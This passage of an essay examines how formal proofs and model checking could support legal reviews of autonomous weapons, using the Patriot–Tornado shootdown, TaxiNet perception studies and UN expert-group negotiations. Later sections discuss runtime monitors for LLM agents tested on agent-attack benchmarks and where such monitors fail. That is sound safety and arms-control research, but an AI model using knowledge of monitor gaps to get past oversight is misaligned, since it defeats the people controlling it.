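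The system that should have replied is called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A ground station or aircraft sends a query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew did not know. Investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission.

The Patriot computer classified contacts by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The software therefore treated silence as evidence of an enemy, much as the boat with the negative condition treats silence as evidence of an empty sea. The crew saw a missile symbol and a contact that did not reply, but the missing reply did not independently confirm the symbol because it had already contributed to it.

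The inquiry found eight contributory factors. Besides the IFF fault and the rules of engagement, they were:

- The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world and not on the known Iraqi threat.
- Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
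- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery could query the encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
- Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries into account when they set the route for returning aircraft.
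- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

The official accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and that its investigators found no negligence by the battery's crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the rules of engagement were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

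Later American reviews support the broader explanation. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the battery's operating procedure was largely automatic. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training had covered little of this. The other aircraft Patriot shot down, a US Navy F/A-18, was mistaken for a ballistic missile.

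Before the flight, ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended confirming that IFF was working instead of relying on the absence of a reported fault. The commander asked for every aircraft to exchange a query and a reply with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would come on for every type of IFF failure.

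### What a proof could have exposed

Suppose a BDI agent had replaced the crew and followed the same rule. The published summary does not quote the rule, but a simplified version might be □(A fire ⇒ B missile_approaching). An agent that shot down the Tornado would have satisfied this rule, as the crew did. To expose the rule's weakness, an engineer would need a property about the aircraft as well as the agent's beliefs.

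AJPF's language has a symbol for this, P, which marks a statement as true in the environment model. The engineer could put friendly aircraft in the model, hide that fact from the agent, let every IFF query succeed or fail, and check:

□(A fire ⇒ ¬P friendly)

Suppose AJPF is asked to verify that the agent never fires at a friendly aircraft. It would soon find a run in which a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed descends towards the battery, the agent believes a missile is approaching, and the agent fires.

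Almost any agent with imperfect sensors would fail this check, so the useful information is how little has to go wrong. In this run, one broken piece of equipment on the aircraft is enough, and a commander could reasonably demand a rule that survives any single failure. But the checker would find this run only if the engineer's model allowed for friendly aircraft that don't reply. A model that assumed every friendly aircraft had working IFF would pass. That was the assumption that mattered most on the night, though a reviewer could at least find it in the model.

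| Contributory factor | Could a proof of the decision layer have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Yes, if friendly aircraft in the model can fail to reply |
| Missing Mode 1 codes | Yes, with a property that the agent completes every IFF check before firing |
| Poor communications | In part: it could show that the agent may fire without the wider picture |
| Firing doctrine and training | In part: a checker that handles time could show that the agent fires without waiting for a new classification |
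| Broad missile criteria | No, they produce the belief from which the proof starts |
| Fault in the Tornado's IFF | No |
| Aircraft routes | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | No |

Even the "yes" answers show only what the rule permits, not how often the situation will arise or what to do about it. Waiting for a new classification would probably have saved the Tornado, but if a real missile had been approaching, the same delay could have killed the battery's crew.

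Engineers could also have formally checked the broad missile criteria. Because these were written into the computer's program, they could have been compared with the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base. The Tornado followed those procedures and met the missile criteria as it began its descent. Given both documents, a program that searched for flight paths satisfying both sets of numbers might have found the overlap before the war.

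## Attempts to include sensors and neural networks in the proof

The patrol boat obeyed its rule in every run and still attacked 19 harmless contacts, because the proof started from the classifier's report. Several research groups have tried to start the proof at the sensor instead. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues gave a simulated aircraft a sensor that sometimes fails (*Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

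They modelled the aircraft for PRISM, the probabilistic checker that Dennis and colleagues later used for the robot on the grid. The model was a short set of reactions, much simpler than the team's BDI agent. With a perfect sensor, it obeyed the head-on rule, the aerodrome rule and the taxi rule in every run. The team then changed how it reacts to an aircraft approaching head-on. With a probability of 0.95 it enters emergency avoidance and turns right, and with a probability of 0.05 it carries on as before. They asked PRISM for the probability that a run never breaks the head-on rule:

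P=? [□(approaching ⇒ emergency_avoid)]

With a sensor that works 95% of the time, the probability of full compliance in a run was 0.867. This is lower than 95% because a single miss makes a run non-compliant. The probability falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, with two approaches and to about 0.86 with three.

Regulators could use such a figure, since some of their requirements are limits on probability. Webster and colleagues mention a limit of one failure in a billion flying hours where a single fault could be catastrophic. But the 95% was an illustration, not a measurement. The model also left out false alarms, which the team considered less of a problem for this rule. An unnecessary right turn is usually harmless, but a false alarm on the patrol boat could kill a fishing crew, so a military version would need to model both kinds of error.

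### From a camera to a table of errors

TaxiNet's errors have been measured. It is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera picture, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller steers by these estimates.

Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did not try to verify the network's arithmetic. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong, and used PRISM to analyse the whole loop. The method has five steps:

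1. Divide the aircraft's positions and headings into a few classes, such as "on the centreline, pointing straight".
2. Run the network on pictures for which the true class is known. The team had 11,108.
3. For each true class, count how often the network gives each answer. The result is a confusion matrix.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities by dividing each one by the total for its true class.
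5. Build a model that draws an estimate with those probabilities, lets the controller steer by it, moves the aircraft, and repeats.

If C(s,y) is the number of pictures in which the aircraft was in class s and the network answered y, step 4 is:

Pr(y | s) = C(s,y) ÷ Σ<sub>y′</sub> C(s,y′)

The probability of moving from class s to class s′ is the sum of Pr(y | s) over the answers y that make the controller steer the aircraft into s′. The model contains no pictures and no network, so a much larger network would not make the model harder to check.

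Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probabilities that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and that it turns too far from the taxiway's direction, and published both as graphs. They also added a run-time guard, which checks inside the network for signs that an answer is likely to be right. If the guard rejects a picture, the aircraft takes another, and after repeated rejections it aborts. The guard passed 82.1% of the pictures. The network had the heading right for 69.99% of all pictures and for 76% of those that passed. The calculated probability of an abort was about one in a million, and they conclude that such guards make the whole system safer.

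The guard is a weak filter, though. If those figures describe the same pictures, it lets through about two-thirds of the wrong headings, and about 42% of the pictures it rejects would have given the right heading. The tiny abort probability also depends on treating the pictures as independent, but a camera facing a low sun would produce one rejected picture after another.

### The same taxiway in the dark

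The analysis assumes that the test pictures represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that the network's errors depend only on the aircraft's class of position and heading. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how badly the first assumption can fail. They split Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and made a separate confusion matrix for each. These are some of the counts for an aircraft that was on the centreline and pointing straight:

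| Network's answer | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, straight (correct) | 964 | 499 |
| On the centreline, turned one way | 44 | 621 |
| On the centreline, turned the other way | 30 | 14 |
| Off the centreline, straight | 18 | 13 |

In the dark, the network gave one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Over all classes, its heading was right for 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each:

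| Light in the two stretches | Probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all pictures | 0.307 |

These figures are worst cases for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. The last row follows the approach of the earlier study, which models a taxiway where the light changes at random from one picture to the next. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright afternoon and just over half the correct value for a dark evening.

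Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose that whenever the aircraft starts a stretch in a position that meets some requirement, the error probability is at most ε in any of the listed conditions, and the aircraft still meets the requirement at the end. Then *k* stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. With an ε of 0.01 and 20 stretches, the limit is about 18%. Nobody has to forecast the light, but every condition that occurs must be on the list, so the rule gives no limit for fog if nobody collected pictures in fog.

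The other assumption fails when errors repeat, as they could for the patrol boat. The four answers in the table imply that the network is wrong about 9% of the time for a centred aircraft in bright light. If errors were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in 40 billion. But a wet patch that reflects the sky might cause ten in a row every time the aircraft rolls towards it. The model therefore treats repeated errors in the same direction as almost impossible, although they are the ones most likely to steer an aircraft off a taxiway.

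### What perception would have to get right

Another approach is to determine which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, rather than measure the network's errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for the taxiing system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They took the camera and the network out of the model and first checked the controller with perfect estimates, which exposes any faults unrelated to perception. An algorithm then worked backwards from the states in which the aircraft breaks the safety rule to derive the "weakest assumption", the loosest condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. In the model, a network is safe with this controller if and only if it meets this condition.

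The team considers it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the condition, so they propose a monitor that checks the estimates during operation. The full condition compares each estimate with the aircraft's true position, which is not available on board, so they derive a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. It permits a sequence of estimates only if the aircraft is certain to stay safe after receiving them.

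This can work on a taxiway because the estimates determine the steering, which determines where the aircraft goes. But nothing the patrol boat does changes whether a contact is hostile, and any report of "hostile" could come from a harmless contact. A monitor that received only those reports would have to block every shot to guarantee that the boat never fires on a harmless contact. To allow any shot under that guarantee, it would need other evidence about the contact.

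### Ranges instead of single figures

A measured error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of tests. If a classifier mislabels 2 harmless contacts out of 100, a standard conservative formula gives a 95% confidence range from about 0.2% to 7%. Over that range, between 5% and 58% of the patrol boat's engagements could be mistakes.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) uses probability ranges in the model instead of single values. The model checker then assumes the worst values within those ranges. The resulting guarantee has two parts, for example 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. The 95% reflects uncertainty from the test data, while the 99% describes the system's behavior. The work's sponsors include the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

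Their method also handles a move to a new environment. It uses fresh data collected there to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If that probability is low, the old guarantee gives little assurance. In two case studies, one synthetic and one with a simulated car, the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones.

For an overall figure, Peper and colleagues recommend the median over all situations in the model, because situations with little data would lower the worst-case figure. But their theorem applies to that worst-case figure. The median can stay high even when almost half of the situations have changed, and for a weapon, those might be the ones involving civilians.

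### One picture and its neighbours

The methods above treat the network as a sealed box with known error rates. Another branch of research proves things about the network itself, most often a property called local robustness. Take a picture *x* that a network labels "fishing boat". The network is robust at *x* within a distance ε if it gives the same label to every picture whose values each differ from those of *x* by at most ε:

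if |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x′) = label(x)

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is often a single step on that scale, a difference a person would not see. A small colour picture with 3,072 values has 3<sup>3072</sup> versions within one step, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can test them all. A typical verification tool instead calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each value inside the network must lie. If the lowest possible score for "fishing boat" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the property holds. If the ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

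The definition doesn't depend on what the picture shows. If *x* is an attacker that the network labels a fishing boat, a robustness proof establishes that the network also mislabels all of *x*'s near neighbours. The proof also doesn't cover the next picture from the camera. If the boat moves a few metres closer, or dusk falls, many pixel values change by far more than one step.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools, in which seven tools received places. The contest set problems on networks of very different sizes:

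| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small colour pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of camera images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and the tools that entered did not necessarily solve them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel and the image generators have only five inputs to vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The vision transformers in the set deliberately have few layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, which is too low for a navy to accept even before verification.

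One of the contest's benchmarks does test whether the network's answer is correct. A generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool must prove that the estimate is within a set margin of the given distance. This is closer to what a weapon would need, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that real images resemble them.

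### Decisions without written plans

In TaxiNet, a neural network handles perception and ordinary software steers. Peper and colleagues also analysed a system in which a network chooses the actions. The task is mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from a picture, and another, trained by trial and error, chooses whether to push left, push right or do nothing.

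The second network has no plans, no guards and nothing that corresponds to a belief such as B hostile, so a property can refer only to its inputs and outputs. Peper and colleagues divided the car's position, speed and estimation error into about 12,000 combinations of small intervals, or cells, and computed where the car could go next from each cell. This is manageable for a toy problem, but ten quantities with 30 intervals each would give about 600 trillion cells.

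Their algorithm also leaves a gap because it tries the learned policy only at the corners of each cell. A neural network could push right at every corner and left somewhere in the middle, and the model would then omit something the car does. Since the network has few inputs, a robustness tool might close this gap by proving that the action stays the same throughout the cell.

A language model is even harder to verify because it accepts almost any text and can respond differently to the same text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this randomness breaks the assumptions of classical verification. It describes a probabilistic logic as an alternative, in which P<sub>≥0.99</sub>[φ] means that φ holds with a probability of at least 0.99. An engineer also cannot rely on a language model's written reasons as if they were a BDI agent's plans. Checking those reasons against the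 ROE would not show that they led to the model's choice, because they are only more output.

According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, it is currently impractical to verify in advance a whole system that contains a large language model. Researchers have instead applied formal rules to the ordinary software around the model or to a record of what it did.

*Agentproof* (2026) takes the first approach by checking an agent's workflow graph, which specifies which steps can follow which, before the agent runs. All 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation could be written as a simple type of temporal formula that a small monitor can check. Like the checks on naval mission orders, it covers the routes between steps but not what the language model will write at each step.

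*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) takes the second approach and applies a monitor to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two benchmarks of attacks on agents that use software tools. Its logic can express time limits and refer to particular objects. It could therefore handle an order that AJPF's language cannot, to warn a boat and then hold fire for thirty seconds. With ◆ for "at some earlier moment", one part of that order is:

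□(fire(c) ⇒ ◆<sub>≥30 s</sub> warned(c))

One rule is that the boat may fire on contact *c* only if it warned *c* at least thirty seconds before. The study's main finding is that the value of monitoring such a rule depends as much on what the log contains as on what the logic can express. If the log recorded only "warning sent", without the time or the contact's name, no logic could check the rule.

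*SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which converts the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. A military version would need another classifier, with its own error rates, to decide whether "go ahead if you're sure" counts as permission to fire.

None of these tests involved a weapon. On a weapon, the monitor would have to block a forbidden shot, as Arkin's ethical governor was meant to do, because reporting it afterwards would be too late. If every command to fire had to pass through a small conventional program, engineers could model-check that program regardless of what the language model did. But the program would also need input on whether the area is clear. If that input came from the same language model, the program could confirm only that the model had reported the area clear, not that the report was correct.

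### When an enemy chooses the errors

TaxiNet's error rates changed with the light, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. The navy would have to measure the patrol boat's classifier again after retraining it, or after sending the boat to a new theatre with different hulls, weather and fishing habits. Peacetime patrols meet plenty of harmless contacts but hardly any attackers. If the boat had met five attackers and recognised all five, a 95% confidence interval for the proportion it misses would still run from 0 to about 52%. In wartime, the crew may never find out what a boat they sank was, in which case the navy could not check whether the classifier had identified it correctly.

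An enemy also chooses its boats deliberately. The patrol boat's classifier misses 5% of attackers on average. Suppose most of those misses are boats with fishing nets on deck. An enemy who discovers this will put nets on every boat, and the miss rate could approach 100% without any change to the classifier. Measuring the miss rate again would help only until the enemy changed the disguise.

A probabilistic checker can represent an enemy without assigning probabilities to the enemy's choices. PRISM accepts models that combine random steps with free choices, and calculates the worst result those choices could produce. An engineer could model sea spray and sensor noise as random, and the disguise as a free choice. For the patrol boat, the result would probably be poor, because a single disguise that always works would make a miss certain in the worst case. A rule that requires a signed permission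 would be more reliable, because an enemy can't forge a signature by putting nets on a deck.

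## Whether a proof could serve a weapons review

Most states have a treaty duty to check new weapons against international law, so government lawyers would normally have to review the patrol boat before the navy could put it into service. The lawyers might receive the engineers' proofs along with other information about the boat, and would have to decide how much to rely on the proofs.

### What Article 36 asks

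The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not, though the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

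Joining the Protocol doesn't guarantee that a state carries out reviews. Ukraine's delegate told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that some parties have no review procedure, while some non-parties have effective ones (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, lawyers from the three armed services conduct the reviews at a military doctrine centre. In the United States, each military department's lawyers review the weapons it buys. No international body inspects the results and Article 36 does not require states to publish them, so outsiders seldom learn which weapons a state has rejected or what technical evidence its lawyers saw. Australia has convened three meetings since 2023 at which government experts described their national practice, but each state decides what to share.

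A reviewer does not have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can commit a war crime with any rifle. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, the question is about the weapon's normal or expected use. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon for use only under certain conditions. The system in Kwik's example, which cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, might be approved for use in an empty desert but not in a town.

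The legal phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers every expected use of the real boat, whereas a model checker examines every run of a model. If the checker finds a run in which the boat breaks a rule, that run may lie outside the expected use, and the reviewer can exclude it with a condition. A result with no such run still doesn't cover anything the engineer left out of the model.

### The review's questions, one at a time

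Review procedures differ, but the questions in this table would come up for most autonomous weapons.

| Question for the reviewer | What a proof about the decision layer contributes |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this weapon outright? | Irrelevant |
| Is it of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering? | Irrelevant |
| Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage? | Irrelevant |
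| Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects? | Supports an answer |
| Can they use it in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions? | Supports an answer |
| Do the limits and permissions set by humans bind it? | Answers the software's part |
| Can investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards? | Supports an answer |

To check a weapon against a treaty ban, a reviewer needs to know about the weapon. A laser designed to blind people, for example, is illegal however carefully a program aims it. Whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or environmental damage also depends mostly on the munition.

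Whether users can direct the boat at a military target depends on both its software and its sensors. The proof shows that the boat fires only on contacts it classifies as hostile. The reviewer can't answer the question from the proof alone, and also needs the classifier's error rates in the waters where the boat will serve and a rough estimate of how many harmless craft sail there.

A proof does most for the limits that humans set. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, lists several such limits, including where the weapon may operate, for how long, and how many engagements it may carry out on its own. For the patrol boat, an engineer could write:

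□(A fire ⇒ (B inside_area ∧ B within_time ∧ B engagements_left))

The program counts engagements, so a proof that it obeys the limit on their number depends on little outside the program. For the time limit, the proof also depends on a working clock. For the area limit, it depends on a correct position, and an enemy who sends the boat false satellite signals could make it calculate that it is still in the harbour. A reviewer should therefore give the three limits different weight, even though they appear in one formula and passed one check.

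*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee its effects, keep its operation within the law, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. A BDI agent makes tracing easier because it can record the beliefs and the plan behind each shot. The engineer could verify that the boat never fires without first writing such a record. Investigators would still have to find out who had loaded the orders and whether the recorded beliefs were true.

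Boulanin and colleagues also describe a disagreement that affects how useful a proof would be. One view is that IHL regulates effects, and armed forces may use any combination of people and machines whose effects are lawful. The other is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements. A lawyer who holds the first view would be interested in a proof that the proposed Dutch targeting system applies its proportionality test correctly. A lawyer who holds the second might consider that proof irrelevant, because a machine made the judgement. Both should be interested in a proof that the boat never fires without an officer's permission. States have not settled this disagreement, so engineers who want their evidence to be relevant to every state's review would do well to start with proofs about permissions.

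### Orders that change after the review

A weapons review assesses whether a weapon complies with the law, whereas ROE govern how a force uses it at a given time. The IHL rules on targeting protect civilians and enemies who are out of the fight, but generally not a force's own aircraft. A reviewer could therefore have approved the Patriot system without considering the danger to the Tornado, although any sensible ROE would have had to address it.

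Suppose reviewers approve the patrol boat for use against surface craft within two miles of the harbour, with an officer on watch. On Monday, the orders allow it to fire within one mile with permission. On Wednesday, a supplemental measure also requires it to warn a contact first. On Friday, a new commander extends the range to five miles.

Monday's proof still holds on Wednesday, but it doesn't cover warnings, so the engineer has to write a new property and check the program against it. The lawyers don't need to repeat their review, because Wednesday's orders only narrow what they approved. Friday's orders go beyond the approved use, so they need a further legal review even if the program passes every check against them.

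Other changes affect the evidence in different ways:

| Change | Proof about the decision layer | Perception tests | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New orders within the approved use | Check the new rule | Still apply | Stands |
| New version of the decision program | Repeat every check | Still apply | Reopen if the change is material |
| Retrained classifier | Stands if the model tried every possible report | Repeat | Reopen if the change is material |
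| New waters or a new enemy | Stands on the same condition | Repeat | Reopen if outside the approved use |
| New munition | Check every rule that depends on it | Probably still apply | Reopen |

If the engineer saved time by excluding "unrealistic" combinations of reports, the proof may also no longer apply in the new waters, because those combinations may occur there.

It would help to separate the limits the lawyers approved from the orders a commander can change. The engineers could build the approved limits into the program as conditions that no order can switch off, and load each day's ROE as data. The checker would then try every order the format allows, including Friday's, and confirm that the boat never fires beyond two miles. A change of orders would then need only a quick check of the orders themselves, like the one the naval group runs on its missions. But a five-mile range might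 be lawful and urgently needed. The commander would need a fast way to reach the reviewers, or would be tempted to ask a technician to remove the limit.

### A file for the reviewer

Some of the evidence described so far would be useless to a lawyer in the form its authors published. A reviewer would need a file that connects the order to the formula, the formula to the program, and the program to the sea. For the patrol boat it might contain the following:

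| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rule text | The order in full, its date, who issued it and who may change it |
| Formal property | The formula, with each belief defined in ordinary words |
| Approval of the translation | A named lawyer's signature, with the cases the lawyer examined |
| Environment model | Every input the checker tried, including silent sensors and late orders |
| Assumptions | Each one in a sentence, with the name of whoever is responsible for testing it |
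| Checker output | Versions of the program and the checker, states explored, failures and repairs, vacuity test, planted errors |
| Perception test data | Counts of right and wrong reports by type of craft, light and sea state |
| Conditions for repeating the check | The changes that end the approval, and who must report them |

The lawyer's approval is the item most likely to become a formality. A lawyer who signs off on a temporal logic formula has approved the engineer's explanation of it. It would be better for the lawyer to write down what the boat should do in concrete cases, such as when the civilian sensor is silent, or when the commander has withdrawn permission but the message has not arrived. The engineer then runs those cases, and any disagreement shows that either the formula or the lawyer's understanding of the order is wrong. For a rule with three conditions, the lawyer can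 check all eight combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, but the lawyer could ask to see only those in which the boat may fire.

The file should also include failed checks. The Executive's engineers learned more about the program from the leftover fuel reading than from most of the checks that passed, and a reviewer who sees no failures has reason to question how thorough the checking was.

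A state that buys its weapons may have trouble assembling such a file. AJPF needs the agent's code, which a manufacturer may refuse to hand over. A United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026 records Türkiye insisting that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A buyer is best placed to demand the code and the test data before it signs the contract. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a SIPRI briefing from March 2026 that treated procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and collect technical assurance.

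### What civil aviation accepts

Aviation regulators already have guidance on when a proof counts as evidence. DO-178C, the standard they use to assess airborne software, lists objectives that a developer must meet, with more of them for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a developer to meet some of those objectives with formal analysis instead of manual reviews or tests.

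DO-333 sets conditions for relying on a proof. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. Some testing is still required, because a proof about source code cannot show that the finished program works on the aircraft's computer.

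A weapons reviewer could adopt all of these conditions. AJPF's notation would probably satisfy the first. The second would take more work, since someone would have to show that neither Java PathFinder nor the layer built on it ever skips a branch. To meet the third, Webster and colleagues would have had to justify their assumption that the Planner always steers right, which their notes only state.

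But DO-333 does not help with the hardest part of a weapons review. Developers use it to show that software meets its requirements, and other people decide whether those requirements make the aircraft safe enough. With an equivalent for weapons, a developer could show that the boat checks for civilians before firing, but not that checking once a minute is a feasible precaution under the law.

An aircraft manufacturer submits its evidence to a regulator that did not order the aircraft, but in a weapons review, the state that wants the weapon also judges it, often through lawyers in the same ministry. This makes a repeatable check more valuable than in aviation, because a second team in the same government could repeat it without relying on the first team's word.

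### The American directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated 3 November, takes the American definition from the 2023 text, which suggests that this version was still current in late 2026.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Depending on the weapon and the situation, an appropriate level might mean deciding on each target or deciding to switch the weapon on in a particular area.

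Its technical requirements are more specific. The hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic tests that allow for an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further instructions. After changes to the system, testers must repeat tests, using automated tools where feasible, to confirm that the safety features still work. The system must also be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

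A saved set of properties would suit the repeated tests well, although the directive does not prescribe model checking. Engineers could check each new version of the program against every property and see which fail.

A proof could also affect how much scrutiny a weapon receives. In general, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. A developer who calls a weapon semi-autonomous is claiming that it never engages a target the operator did not select, and a model checker could test that claim against the program. The claim would mean little if the operator could select "whatever the classifier marks as hostile", so the reviewer would have to examine what counts as selecting.

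The directive is internal policy, and the department can change it without asking Congress or any other state. It allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior officials' approval, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

### The expert group's text

The UN meeting at which Ukraine spoke was a session of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group decides by consensus and works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report containing elements for a possible international instrument.

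The December 2025 rolling text recommended that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that a few participants in a later consultation wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation for states. By September, the draft used "must" but tied the duty to each state's existing obligations.

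That restates what parties to the Protocol are already obliged to do. It looks like a victory for the campaigners, but it may be a step backwards for other states, because the December recommendation was addressed to every state. In a statement the United Nations recorded on the day of adoption, Türkiye explained that it is not a party to the Protocol, that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that the text creates no new duties.

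Delegates also argued about which changes to a weapon should trigger a new review. The December text referred to modifications with a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A later draft used "substantial". Britain preferred "material", a term weapons lawyers know better, and according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair adopted it because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. The size of an edit is a bad guide to whether a new review is needed, since changing a single digit in the Dutch targeting system could make it approve an attack it had classed as illegal.

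On testing, the December text called for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. Mexico, Ukraine and Australia wanted to keep the word "realistic" in September. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security asked for tests in environments that represent the weapon's expected use, because otherwise a developer could test in a few convenient ones. The taxiing network that did well in bright light and badly in the dark supports their concern. Britain argued that simulations may be unnecessary if other means can establish the weapon's performance. The British delegate did not mention formal proofs, but this wording would allow them more readily than the other proposals would.

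Some delegations also objected to the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", arguing that IHL contains no such requirements. The joint statement's response was that predictability is implicit in the existing rules, since nobody can take precautions or assess proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. This seems right, and a proof alone cannot make a weapon predictable in that sense, because an attack's effects also depend on the sensors.

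The chair presented the adopted report a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He or she described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Counterexamples and plans written in Gwendolen would both help to meet this requirement.

The report's definition may give model checkers another use. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the definition depends on whether a system is "capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without a human operator stepping in. Before adoption, the chair stressed that the system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer who says that its drone falls outside the definition is therefore making a claim about every run of the program. Tests can only refute such a claim. A proof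 could come closer to establishing it, provided that nobody can turn off the verified restriction with a software setting.

### Weapons that learn after approval

A review examines a weapon as it is at the time of the review. Lundgren and Wood consider it almost certain that nobody could adequately test and verify a system that learns in real time and may alter its own program. They mention this in passing, as a reason not to make such learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, and cite other researchers for the details. The claim is persuasive for a weapon that can change anything about itself, but whether it holds for other weapons depends on which part learns.

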